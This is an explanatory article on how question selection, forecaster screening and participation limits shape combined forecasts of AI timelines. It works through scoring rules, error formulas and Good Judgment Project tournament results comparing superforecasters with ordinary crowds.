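# How question selection, forecaster screening and participation limits affect combined forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophic risk

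## How forecasts are collected, combined and scored

A combined forecast is a single probability or date computed from many people's forecasts. Organisations use combined forecasts when there is little past data, for instance to estimate the probability of a change of government or the arrival date of a new technology. Estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human professionals, and of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, are often combined forecasts.

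Combining forecasts can help because people know different things and make different mistakes. Averaging tends to cancel independent errors, but it does not remove a bias that everyone shares, however many people take part. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe full cancellation as an idealised case and note that the benefit shrinks when errors are correlated.

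The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting competitions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked all three groups when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The question uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR calls the length of task a model can manage its "time horizon", a phrase forecasters also use for the time between a forecast and the outcome.

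### Tournaments, markets and surveys

In a forecasting tournament, which some researchers call a prediction poll, the organiser publishes a list of questions, and participants enter a probability for each, which they may revise as news comes in. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser scores and ranks the participants. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011, with more than 200 questions on topics from the oil price to clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, a university research programme, won it. The website Metaculus works similarly but has no closing date, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast.

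In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, rather than stating probabilities. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI model passes the eight-hour mark by the end of 2028, and it trades at $0.30. That price is usually read as a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% will see the contract as underpriced and buy it, which pushes the price up. The latest price is the combined forecast.

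In the classic design, traders deal only with one another, so a trader who finds nobody on the other side cannot trade. Robin Hanson proposed an alternative in which a computer program always stands ready to quote a price. For a yes/no question the program follows this formula, where y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares traded so far and b is a constant that the organiser sets:

price of Yes = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

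The Good Judgment Project's markets set b at 250, so buying 100 Yes shares in a new market moves the price from $50 to $59.87. With a larger b, the same purchase moves the price less.

Economists have disputed whether a prediction market price can be read as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, treat it as one by assuming that traders are indifferent to risk, which they consider reasonable because the sums at stake are usually small. Charles Manski objected the same year that little theory supported the practice. In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, set out conditions under which the price equals the mean of traders' beliefs, and found that in a broad class of models it is usually close to that mean. A price is therefore roughly an average of traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who trade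 more.

An expert survey questions people the organiser has chosen for their knowledge of the subject, either once or in successive rounds. It is the easiest of the three methods to set up, and it can cover questions that markets handle badly. A bet on an event in 2050 ties up a trader's money until then, whereas a survey takes about an hour of a respondent's time. Surveys seldom give respondents a track record on what they are predicting, but respondents may still answer carefully. In the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

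### From many answers to one number

If five hypothetical panellists expect the eight-hour mark in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2060, the median, or middle answer, is 2030. The mean is 2036 because the one late answer raises it. If the fifth panellist says 2200 instead, the mean rises to 2064 and the median does not change. If the fifth says "never", the mean cannot be computed, but the median is still 2030. This is why surveys about dates nearly always give medians. However, a median ignores how far the outliers are from the other answers, and a forecaster who gives an extreme answer sometimes knows something the others don't.

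A weighted average gives some people more influence than others. If the second panellist, who said 2028, has 16 times the weight of each of the others, the mean of the original five answers falls from 2036 to 2030. According to Atanasov and colleagues, in the Good Judgment Project's final season the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams had about 16 times the weight of the one with median accuracy. The weighting formula also favoured people who updated often, spent more time on the site and did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. For the ordinary teams, it used only the most recent fifth of the forecasts.

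The project then "extremised" the result, which means it pushed the averaged probability away from 50%. If p is the average and a is a constant above 1, the adjusted figure is pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a set to 1.5, as it was for those teams, an average of 70% becomes 78%.

Metaculus has published two kinds of combined forecast. Its "Community Prediction" is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Its "Metaculus Prediction", as Metaculus described it on the Effective Altruism Forum, weights forecasters by past performance and extremises the result. The same forecasters can therefore produce two different numbers for the same question, one of which is already screened for skill.

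Markets allow a similar choice through contract design. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that a contract that pays only if an event occurs yields a probability, one that pays in proportion to a quantity yields a mean, and an even-money bet on whether the quantity will exceed a movable cutoff yields a median. A series of contracts on "by 2028", "by 2029" and so on would give nearly the whole probability distribution for a date.

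### Resolution, scores and calibration

No one can score a forecast until someone rules on how the question came out. This ruling is called the resolution, and the organiser sets the criteria for it in advance. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, because two people who have read them carefully should agree on what would count. In its guidance, Metaculus rejects the question "When will the United States collapse?" and suggests asking for the country's score in a named annual report instead. If the facts remain unclear, or events overturn an assumption behind the question, the site's administrators rule it ambiguous or annul it, and no one's forecast is scored.

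Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that, to set clear criteria, a forecasting platform has to narrow a broad idea such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) to something it can verify. They think this probably makes market and platform dates earlier than survey dates, because narrower targets are easier to hit. Language models drafted their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers directed and checked the work.

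The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Brier devised for the United States Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It has two versions for yes/no questions, and anyone comparing studies has to know which one each study uses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability that an AI model will pass the eight-hour mark by the end of 2028, and one does. The score is 0.09 if only the squared error for "yes" is counted, and 0.18 if the squared errors for "yes" and "no" are added together.

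- On the 0-to-1 scale the score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not": (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.
- On the 0-to-2 scale, which is Brier's own, one adds the squared gap for the other answer. The forecaster gave 30% to "does not pass", which came out at 0, so the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

If the model had failed to pass, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.98. Lower is better on both scales. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. For yes/no questions, the second score is always double the first. Tetlock and colleagues describe the first scale, which uses a single squared gap, while Atanasov and colleagues use the second, which runs from 0 to 2, even though the two groups share authors and data.

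The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters score best on average when they state what they believe. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper, and the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is also proper. Some natural-looking rules are not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were simply the probability given to what happened, an honest forecast of 17% would earn 0.72 on average, while a dishonest forecast of 5% would earn 0.80.

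Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and so on for other probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters had said 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They were overconfident, and he advised them to adjust their scale. But forecasters can be well calibrated without being able to tell wet days from dry ones. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, worse than the 0.19 that the actual forecasts scored.

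A forecaster's score on one question is very little evidence of skill. If someone believes an event is 80% likely but reports 99%, they score better than they would have by reporting 80% whenever the event happens. This habit shows up as a worse average score only over many questions, so skill takes longer to measure when questions have long time horizons. The median question in the Good Judgment Project's four seasons stayed open for 82 days, so a participant could collect dozens of scores in a year. Someone who forecasts an event in 2050 waits 24 years for the first.

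### The three filters

Before any averaging starts, the organiser of the AI panel has made three decisions, and each of them can move the final number.

Question selection covers which questions people see, which ones they answer and which ones count in the scoring. The simplest form of selection is the choice of wording. In the same round as the eight-hour question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming this happens before 2100. This question and the eight-hour question describe different events, so their answers can differ without contradiction, but a newspaper reporting "when experts expect powerful AI" could cite either 2030 or 2050 from the same survey. Who chooses the questions also varies. Intelligence officials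 chose them in the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. On Metaculus, users can propose questions, moderators choose among them, and each forecaster decides which to answer.

Forecaster screening means keeping only some people, or giving them more weight, based on a track record, a test, expertise or some other sign of skill. An organiser who wanted a single date for the eight-hour mark could publish 2028, 2030 or 2037, depending on which group they chose. The same three groups gave similar medians when the Institute asked how long a task AI would manage, at 80% success, by the end of 2026: 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The choice of group seems to have mattered more when the question looked further ahead, but two questions are too few to establish a pattern. The panel's superforecasters earned the title in geopolitical forecasting, and some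 of them qualified on Good Judgment Open, a public online tournament.

A participation limit is a ceiling on how many people may take part or on how much each may stake. The term covers three situations that people often run together:

| Limit | Example | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Few forecasters | A panel that admits a dozen people | There are fewer separate errors to cancel, and one odd answer counts for more |
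| Few traders | Company markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens, with 20 to 60 people | Trades are rare, so the price can go stale or jump on a single order |
| Small stakes | The Iowa Electronic Markets, which capped positions at $500 | A confident trader cannot push the price as far, whether well informed or not |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who describe both the company markets and the Iowa cap, were struck by how accurate the very thin company markets were. A market with few traders can therefore be accurate. A cap on stakes also doesn't imply a small number of traders, since thousands of people can each bet a little.

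Screening forecasters usually also makes the group smaller. An organiser who keeps only the best 2% of a crowd cuts its size by a factor of fifty. If the smaller group then forecasts more accurately than the full crowd, its greater skill has outweighed any accuracy lost by having fewer forecasters. Measuring that loss would require comparing small and large groups of equal skill.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

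Mathematical theory shows what follows from assumptions about, for example, the size and overlap of forecasters' errors, but it doesn't show how large those errors are or how much they overlap in forecasts about AI.

Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without training, so differences in accuracy could be attributed to these conditions. Researchers cannot randomly assign skill, however, and the project only partly controlled even how elite forecasters were allocated. In the last season, 107 people who had been active as elite forecasters the year before chose between teams and a market, and 85 chose teams. Researchers can instead study skill through a parallel comparison, in which different groups answer the same questions over the same period. This gives good evidence about which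 group did better, but weaker evidence about why.

Forecasting platforms hold records of large numbers of forecasts across many subjects and years, so analysts can test how a different rule for selecting or combining them would have performed. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* uses Metaculus data to test whether a few accomplished forecasters would have improved on the whole crowd. However, people on an open platform choose which questions to answer and when, so a good record may reflect either skill or a choice of easy questions. Surveys avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions. They are a good way to measure how answers vary with the group surveyed and the wording, but researchers cannot tell from them which group was right until the events happen.

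The events that people most want forecast have not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues point out that no one has a track record in predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know forecasting, but the RAND team finds no empirical basis for weighting one against the other. The same problems apply to probabilities of catastrophe. If any of the panel's three medians is roughly right, the eight-hour question will be resolved by the late 2030s. The AGI question may stay open past the middle of the century, and the evidence for every filter now applied to it comes from other questions.

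## What theory says screening can and cannot improve

Suppose an organiser has forecasts from 100 people and knows roughly who the best forecasters are. The organiser can publish the average of all 100 forecasts or of only those from the best few people. Which average is more accurate depends on the error the forecasters share and on how widely their answers vary.

### The error of an averaged forecast

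The right answer, t, is the date itself for a date question and the event's true probability for a yes/no question. Forecaster i answers t + b + eᵢ, where b is the error everyone shares and eᵢ is that person's own noise. The noise has mean zero and variance s², and is independent across forecasters.

The average of n such answers is t + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Averaging leaves b as it was. The sum of n independent noise terms has variance ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The expected squared error is the square of the constant part plus the variance of the random part:

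mean squared error = b² + s²/n

If forecasters have a shared error of b = 0.10 and individual noise of s = 0.30, one forecaster alone has an expected squared error of 0.10, nearly all of it from noise. The average of 100 forecasters has an expected squared error of 0.0109. Adding another 900 would lower it only to 0.0101, because nearly all of the remaining error is shared.

Now let the organiser keep only the best, who have half the shared error and less noise:

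| Group | b | s | b² | s²/n | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.0109 |
| Best 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 0.0105 |
| Best 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| The same 20 on a new subject | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0225 | 0.0020 | 0.0245 |

Individually, the best five forecast much better than the crowd's members, but their average is hardly more accurate than the crowd's because five people are too few to cancel the noise. The average of 20 people of the same quality has less than half the crowd's error. But if those 20 forecast a subject on which their shared error is 0.15, while the crowd's stays at 0.10, their average has more than twice the crowd's error.

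The benefit of screening also depends on which kind of error it reduces. Suppose a screen finds 20 people who are steadier than the crowd (s = 0.20) but share its bias (b = 0.10). Their average has an error of 0.0120, slightly worse than the full crowd's, because averaging 100 people had already removed most of the noise. Screening a large crowd therefore helps only if it lowers the shared error. Steadiness matters more on a small panel. The average of ten ordinary forecasters has an error of 0.0190, compared with 0.0140 for ten steadier ones with the same bias.

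### When errors are correlated

Forecasters read the same news and often each other's forecasts, so their noise is not independent. If each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the s²/n in the formula becomes s² × [1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n], which never falls below ρs², however large n is. Even a ρ of 0.1 raises the error of the 100 from 0.0109 to 0.0198. Their average then has as much noise as the average of about nine independent people.

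At the same correlation, the best 20 still do well, with an error of 0.0083. But a screen can select people who think alike, and those who pass may then discuss the questions together. If that raises their correlation to 0.4, their error rises to 0.0197 and they lose their advantage over the crowd.

Shared error b shifts the group's forecasts in the same direction on every question, whereas correlated noise makes them too high on some questions and too low on others. An analyst can tell the two apart over many questions, but not on a single question, such as the year AGI arrives, because there both move the whole group away from the true answer.

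Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, work with a more general formula, in which every forecaster can have a different bias, variance and weight, and any two can be correlated to any degree. The quantity being forecast may also vary from case to case. The expected squared error of the weighted average is then:

(bias of the average)² + variance of the average − 2 × covariance of the average with the outcome + variance of the outcome

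Forecasters do better on the covariance term when their answers rise and fall with what happens. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its average has a lower expected error than a randomly chosen member, even when skilled members are more likely to be chosen. They found that a weighted average almost always meets this definition unless the organiser can identify the best member with certainty.

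The test is not very demanding, though. It is a reanalysis of a sports-betting experiment in which researchers gave people information that biased their predictions. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still beat its individual members. This is good evidence against relying on one star forecaster, but it leaves open whether 20 selected people beat 100 unselected ones.

A crowd does best when its members' errors are negatively correlated, so the most useful recruit may be a weaker forecaster who errs differently. If two unbiased forecasters each have errors with a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.8, the expected squared error of their average is 0.0360. Replacing one of them with a less accurate forecaster, whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.25, reduces it to 0.0256. According to *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, diversity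 trades off linearly against individual accuracy in large groups, and a screen that ranks people only on their own scores does not account for this trade-off.

### Regression to the mean and transfer

So far we have assumed that the organiser knows who the best forecasters are. In practice, the organiser has only forecasters' past scores, which reflect both skill and luck. People at the top of a ranking tend to be skilled, but they also tend to have been lucky, and the luck does not carry over. Their next scores will on average be closer to everyone else's even if their skill has not changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

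How far the scores fall back depends on the reliability of the first score, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. The correlation between score and skill is √r, so a selected group that averages z standard deviations above the mean score has an expected skill √r × z standard deviations above the mean. When scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average z = 2.42. With r = 0.5, their expected skill is 1.71 standard deviations above the mean. In a second, equally reliable contest, luck would affect scores again, and the group would average only 1.21 standard deviations above the mean score, half their original lead.

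The organiser may want these people for a different task. Let c be the correlation, across the original pool, between skill on the first set of questions and skill on the target task. Then:

expected advantage on the target task = c × √r × z

| Correlation between the two skills (c) | Expected advantage of the top 2%, with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 standard deviations |
| 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 |

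The formula assumes that skill and luck add up, that both follow bell curves, that luck in the first contest is unrelated to skill at either task, and that the two skills are linearly related. The advantage is measured in standard deviations of skill on the target task, so it amounts to little when people barely differ in that skill. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) notes that this happens when a task is very easy or very hard, because no one stands out as the best. It also warns that people often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise, so a screen based on reputation may have a very low r.

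Researchers have measured r for geopolitical tournaments, but c is much harder to measure for a subject on which few questions have resolved. A longer record raises r but not c. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, implies that a record nine times as long raises r from 0.5 to 0.9. That increases the expected advantage from 1.71 to 2.30 if c is 1, but only from 0.51 to 0.69 if c is 0.3.

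If c is 0, the organiser has in effect picked 20 ordinary people. In the earlier example, their average has an error of 0.0145, compared with 0.0109 for the full 100. The selected group has a larger shared error than the crowd, as in the last row of the first table, only if something that helped its members on the old questions misleads them on the new ones.

Screening for past accuracy could favour forecasters who are sceptical about change. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed Good Judgment Project questions and estimated that the status quo changed on only about 19% of them. Forecasters who expected little to change would have done well on such questions. On a fast-moving subject, the same expectation would make them err in the same direction, and some forecasts of AI benchmarks have predicted too little change.

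### Why short records pick lucky people

In a hypothetical forecasting contest, every event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this and always says 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. A second always says 60%, which scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, or 0.26 on average. The second forecaster loses by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck moves the gap on each question 0.10 above or below that average.

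Over 100 questions, the expected gap grows to 1 point and its standard deviation is also 1 point, so the worse forecaster finishes ahead about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the expected gap is 4 points and the standard deviation is only 2, so that chance falls to about 2%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the same two figures for a forecaster whose probabilities are 10% off.

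To win a real contest, the best forecaster has to beat many rivals at once. Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, ran an online competition in which participants gave probabilities for the 64 matches. Of the 511 people and models that registered, 57 forecast every match, and a statistical model won the competition.

The researchers then asked how often the best forecaster would win such a contest. They treated the actual winner's probabilities as the true odds, simulated 100,000 tournaments with them, and scored the same 57 sets of forecasts each time. This made the actual winner the best forecaster by definition, yet it came first in only 28.2% of the simulations and finished outside the top four in 34.5%. A tournament would have needed about 576 matches to give it a 95% chance of winning. When they instead treated the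 probabilities of the third-placed entry, an average of bookmakers' odds, as true, that entry won 5.8% of the time and would have needed about 1,024 matches for the same chance.

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament may well not be among its most accurate contestants. Good but unexceptional forecasters can greatly outnumber the very best, so one of them is likely to have a lucky run. The result depends on how Aldous assumed accuracy was distributed among contestants, in a model he calls only somewhat plausible.

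Both simulations are about finding the single best forecaster, which is harder than finding a good group. A top 2% will include some lucky people, but in the calculation above the group still has a large advantage in skill when half the variation in scores is luck.

Inácio and colleagues also tried screening in the actual contest. Before each match, they averaged the forecasts of whoever led the ranking at that point. They then ranked these averages alongside the participants and some other methods, 71 entries in all:

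| Forecast | Points | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by contribution to the crowd | 4,601 | 6 |
| Average of everyone | 4,567 | 12–13 (tied) |
| Top 20 so far | 4,553 | 17 |
| Top 5 so far | 4,525 | 23 |
| Leader so far | 4,438 | 40 |

The smaller the selected group, the worse it did, but the differences over 64 matches were small enough that they could be luck. The test was also hard on screening, because the early selections were based on only a handful of matches. Budescu and Chen's method, in the top row, compares the crowd's past scores with and without each person. It drops anyone whose presence made the crowd worse and weights the rest by how much they helped. This gives credit to people who correct the others' mistakes, as Davis-Stober and colleagues' results suggest a screen should. In longer simulated contests, the method improved more than the plain average did, although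 it needed some hundreds of forecasts to pull ahead.

Competition can also distort the scores that organisers use for screening. If only first place earns a prize, someone in third place near the end has a reason to exaggerate their forecasts and hope for luck. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition had a similar effect on superforecasters. In the last ten days before an outcome, superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary team members, apparently because they gave unlikely events probabilities too close to zero.

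### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Screening 100 people down to 20 is a crude form of weighting, in which those who pass get one-twentieth each and the rest get nothing. When economists estimated finer weights from data, a simple average often did better, even though Bates and Granger had worked out in 1969 how to choose the weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and several recent papers, including *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), still address it.

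An example with two forecasters illustrates the main explanation. Suppose both are unbiased and their errors are independent, with s = 0.20 for one and s = 0.25 for the other. The best weights are 61% and 39%, which give an expected squared error of 0.0244. Equal weights give 0.0256. Knowing the best weights exactly would cut the expected squared error by only 0.0012, or about 5%.

Nobody knows them exactly. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), drawing on work by Claeskens and colleagues, gives the cost of estimating them as

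var(ŵ) × var(y₁ − y₂)

where ŵ is the estimated weight and y₁ − y₂ is the difference between the two forecasts. In this example the second factor is 0.1025. If the estimated weight is typically off by 15 percentage points, the cost is 0.15² × 0.1025 = 0.0023, nearly twice what the ideal weights could gain.

The ideal weight is 61%, so equal weights are off by 11 points. Estimated weights do better than equal weights only if they are usually off by less than that, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that they are often off by more.

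Correlated errors make the weights harder to estimate. If the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the ideal weights are 100% and 0%, but at 0.9 they are 140% and −40%, so a small mistake about the correlation changes the weights a lot. Weights can also go out of date if the forecasters' relative accuracy changes, as it may when the subject is changing.

Even ideal weights often improve little on equal ones. If all forecasters' errors have the same variance and every pair of errors is equally correlated, equal weights are ideal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the possible gain is often too small to offset the error in estimating the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that standard tests generally cannot detect a difference in accuracy between estimated and equal weights.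 Some reported advantages for either method may therefore be due to chance.

The puzzle is a weaker objection to the weights that forecasting tournaments use, because those weights can require fewer estimates. Much of the research concerns economic models, where each model's weight is estimated separately. A tournament can instead apply one rule to everybody, such as giving more weight to people with better past scores, and estimate only how strongly the weights should depend on those scores. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* makes a similar case for correcting bias once, in the average, because correcting each forecast separately means estimating many more quantities.

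### Bias, information and noise

The formula b² + s²/n does not account for knowledge. Two forecasters can both be unbiased and steady while one knows more about the subject. The Bias-Information-Noise model, which Satopää and colleagues introduced in 2021, includes this difference.

They illustrate the difference between information, noise and bias with two tosses of a fair coin, where the task is to give the probability of two heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation is information. A person who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first toss will also alternate between 50% and 0%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome. A person who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss, which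 is bias.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of everything past and future that bears on the outcome. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z, and the model defines:

- bias as the mean of Z minus the mean of Z\*
- information as the covariance of Z with Z\*, which runs from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (perfect knowledge)
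- noise as the variance of Z minus that covariance

To separate the components, the model has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because they would correct for any they knew about. It also assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected level of each component.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, on yes/no questions that stayed open for no more than 180 days. On 140 questions, individual superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained people working alone:

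| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the untrained group's Brier score that the difference removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 23.5% |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 8.1% |

About half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals came from lower noise. Averaging also reduces noise for ordinary forecasters, so the superforecasters' lead should shrink when one compares the averages of two large groups instead of individuals. Some of the lead could remain, because averaging cannot remove noise that forecasters share, and superforecasters also had more information and probably less bias. Under the model, the probability that they were less biased is 90% when they are compared with untrained individuals, but only 73% when they are compared with trained teams. Selection also doesn't explain the whole gap with untrained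 individuals, because superforecasters worked in teams.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the same model to study what different ways of combining forecasts improve. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals cut the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but about 0.02 of that gain was lost because the average was too close to 50% and lost some of what individuals knew. A probit average, which converts each probability to a point on a bell-curve scale, averages the points and converts the result back to a probability, could avoid most of this loss.

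| Method | Noise | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | Much lower | Higher | Slightly lower |
| Probit average | Much lower | About the same | About the same |
| Probit average weighted by past accuracy and frequency of updating | Much lower | Somewhat lower | Somewhat higher |
| Recalibrated probit average | Much lower | Lower | Higher |
| Prediction market | Lower | Lower | Higher |

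Recalibration shifts and stretches the average forecast by amounts learned from past questions, and extremising is one form of it. Recalibration reduced bias and added information more than weighting people by their record did. Adding those weights to a recalibrated average increased information only slightly. Markets improved accuracy the most among the methods that need no past scores, and were the best at drawing out what individual traders knew. The market evidence is more limited because it comes from two markets in a single year.

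A simple average of superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as more elaborate ways of combining them, except shortly before the outcome. Satopää and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining disagreement among superforecasters was noise and that they had little private knowledge left to combine.

These comparisons covered horizons of up to 60 days. At the longer horizons, reducing bias helped more than pooling information, probably because few people have special knowledge of events that are still far off. If this pattern holds over years or decades, correcting bias would matter more for AI timelines than finding the best-informed people. But a correction for AGI forecasts would have to be based on forecasts about other subjects, and it would help only if forecasters err in the same direction on those subjects as on AGI.

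## Tournament comparisons of screened and unscreened forecasters

The most direct evidence on screening comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to forecast the same questions, mostly on geopolitics and economics, and the Good Judgment Project won. The tournament had four seasons of about nine months each, in which 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions resolved.

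The project recruited through mailing lists, professional societies, research institutes and alumni associations. Recruits needed a bachelor's degree, and they completed about two hours of tests and an hour of training before their first forecast. Even the "unscreened" forecasters were therefore more educated and more patient than the general public.

At the end of each season, the project invited the top 2% of each experimental group to become superforecasters in the next one. It ranked people by Brier score if they had stated probabilities and by final earnings if they had traded in a market. Anyone who skipped a question in the probability groups received a typical score for it, so avoiding hard questions brought no direct reward, and people who answered only a few questions stayed close to the average however well they did. The top 2% were therefore both accurate and hard-working. They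 kept their status in later seasons unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary forecasters.

### Elite and sub-elite crowds

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters for both a market and a set of teams. Atanasov and colleagues compared four groups on the same 136 questions. One group of 122 superforecasters traded in a market, while another 139 worked in ten teams, where they shared information but entered their own probabilities. Ordinary forecasters, whom the paper calls "sub-elite", formed a parallel market and parallel teams. One of these groups had 404 people and the other 430, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which was which.

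| Method | Brier score, sub-elite crowd | Brier score, elite crowd | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |
| Teams, weighted and extremised average | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
| Teams, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 | 27% |

The scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, and cover every day that a question was open. Across the markets and the weighted team forecasts, the elite crowds scored 0.045 lower than the sub-elite crowds, even though the sub-elite crowds were about three times as large. The standard error was 0.010, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.025 to 0.065, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

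Teams scored 0.015 better than markets across 136 questions, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.005 to 0.035. The result is therefore consistent with no difference between the two methods, or with a modest advantage for teams.

Selecting better forecasters also improved accuracy more than using a better formula for combining forecasts. A simple average of the superforecasters' predictions scored 0.166, while the most elaborate combination of ordinary forecasters' predictions scored 0.203. The elaborate formula is also a form of screening, because it gives much more weight to people with good records, so the last row of the table is the cleanest comparison of screened and unscreened crowds.

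The elite and sub-elite teams were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters' lead came from discrimination, meaning that they were better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't.

The superforecasters' lead was an average over many questions. The standard errors imply that the gap between an elite and a sub-elite crowd varied by about 0.16 from question to question, more than three times its average size. An organiser can therefore expect to gain from using superforecasters across 136 questions, but has much less assurance of a gain on a single question, such as the year AGI arrives, even if that question resembles those in the tournament.

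### Skill, effort and special treatment

The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to markets or teams, so the comparison between methods for that group is close to a true experiment. The comparison between elite and sub-elite crowds is less controlled, because superforecasters differed from the others in several ways besides skill.

The elite forecasters had at least a season of practice, while 62% of the sub-elite forecasters had just joined. The elite forecasters also received a title and invitations to workshops with paid travel. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, studied 515 of the tournament's more active solo forecasters, who averaged two forecasts per question.

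Traders in the elite market worked alone, and 100 of the 122 had not been in an elite team the season before. Their market still beat the sub-elite market by 20%, so the advantage did not depend on superforecasters working together. Practice, status and effort could still explain part of the advantage.

Results from the third season are harder to interpret. All the superforecasters worked in teams that season, and those in their second elite year scored 0.025 better than newcomers promoted from solo forecasting. The returning superforecasters may have improved during their year in an elite team, or the less committed ones may have left.

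An organiser who sends superforecasters a one-off survey would probably gain less than the tournament's 20–27% advantage, because the survey captures their skill but not the teamwork or months of updating.

The sub-elite crowd also lacked the best forecasters, because the project had removed them. If the 139 superforecasters in teams had rejoined the ordinary teams, they would have made up about a quarter of the combined group. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, so a simple average of everyone's forecasts would have scored about 0.213 or lower, assuming that everyone answered every question. That would reduce the superforecasters' lead from 0.062 to 0.047 or less.

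### How small a select crowd can be

Atanasov and colleagues tested the effect of crowd size by leaving out elite teams. The simple average scored 0.166 with all ten teams and 0.176 with only two teams, or 24 to 28 people. Each of the ten pairs of teams they tried still beat the best weighted forecast from more than 400 ordinary forecasters.

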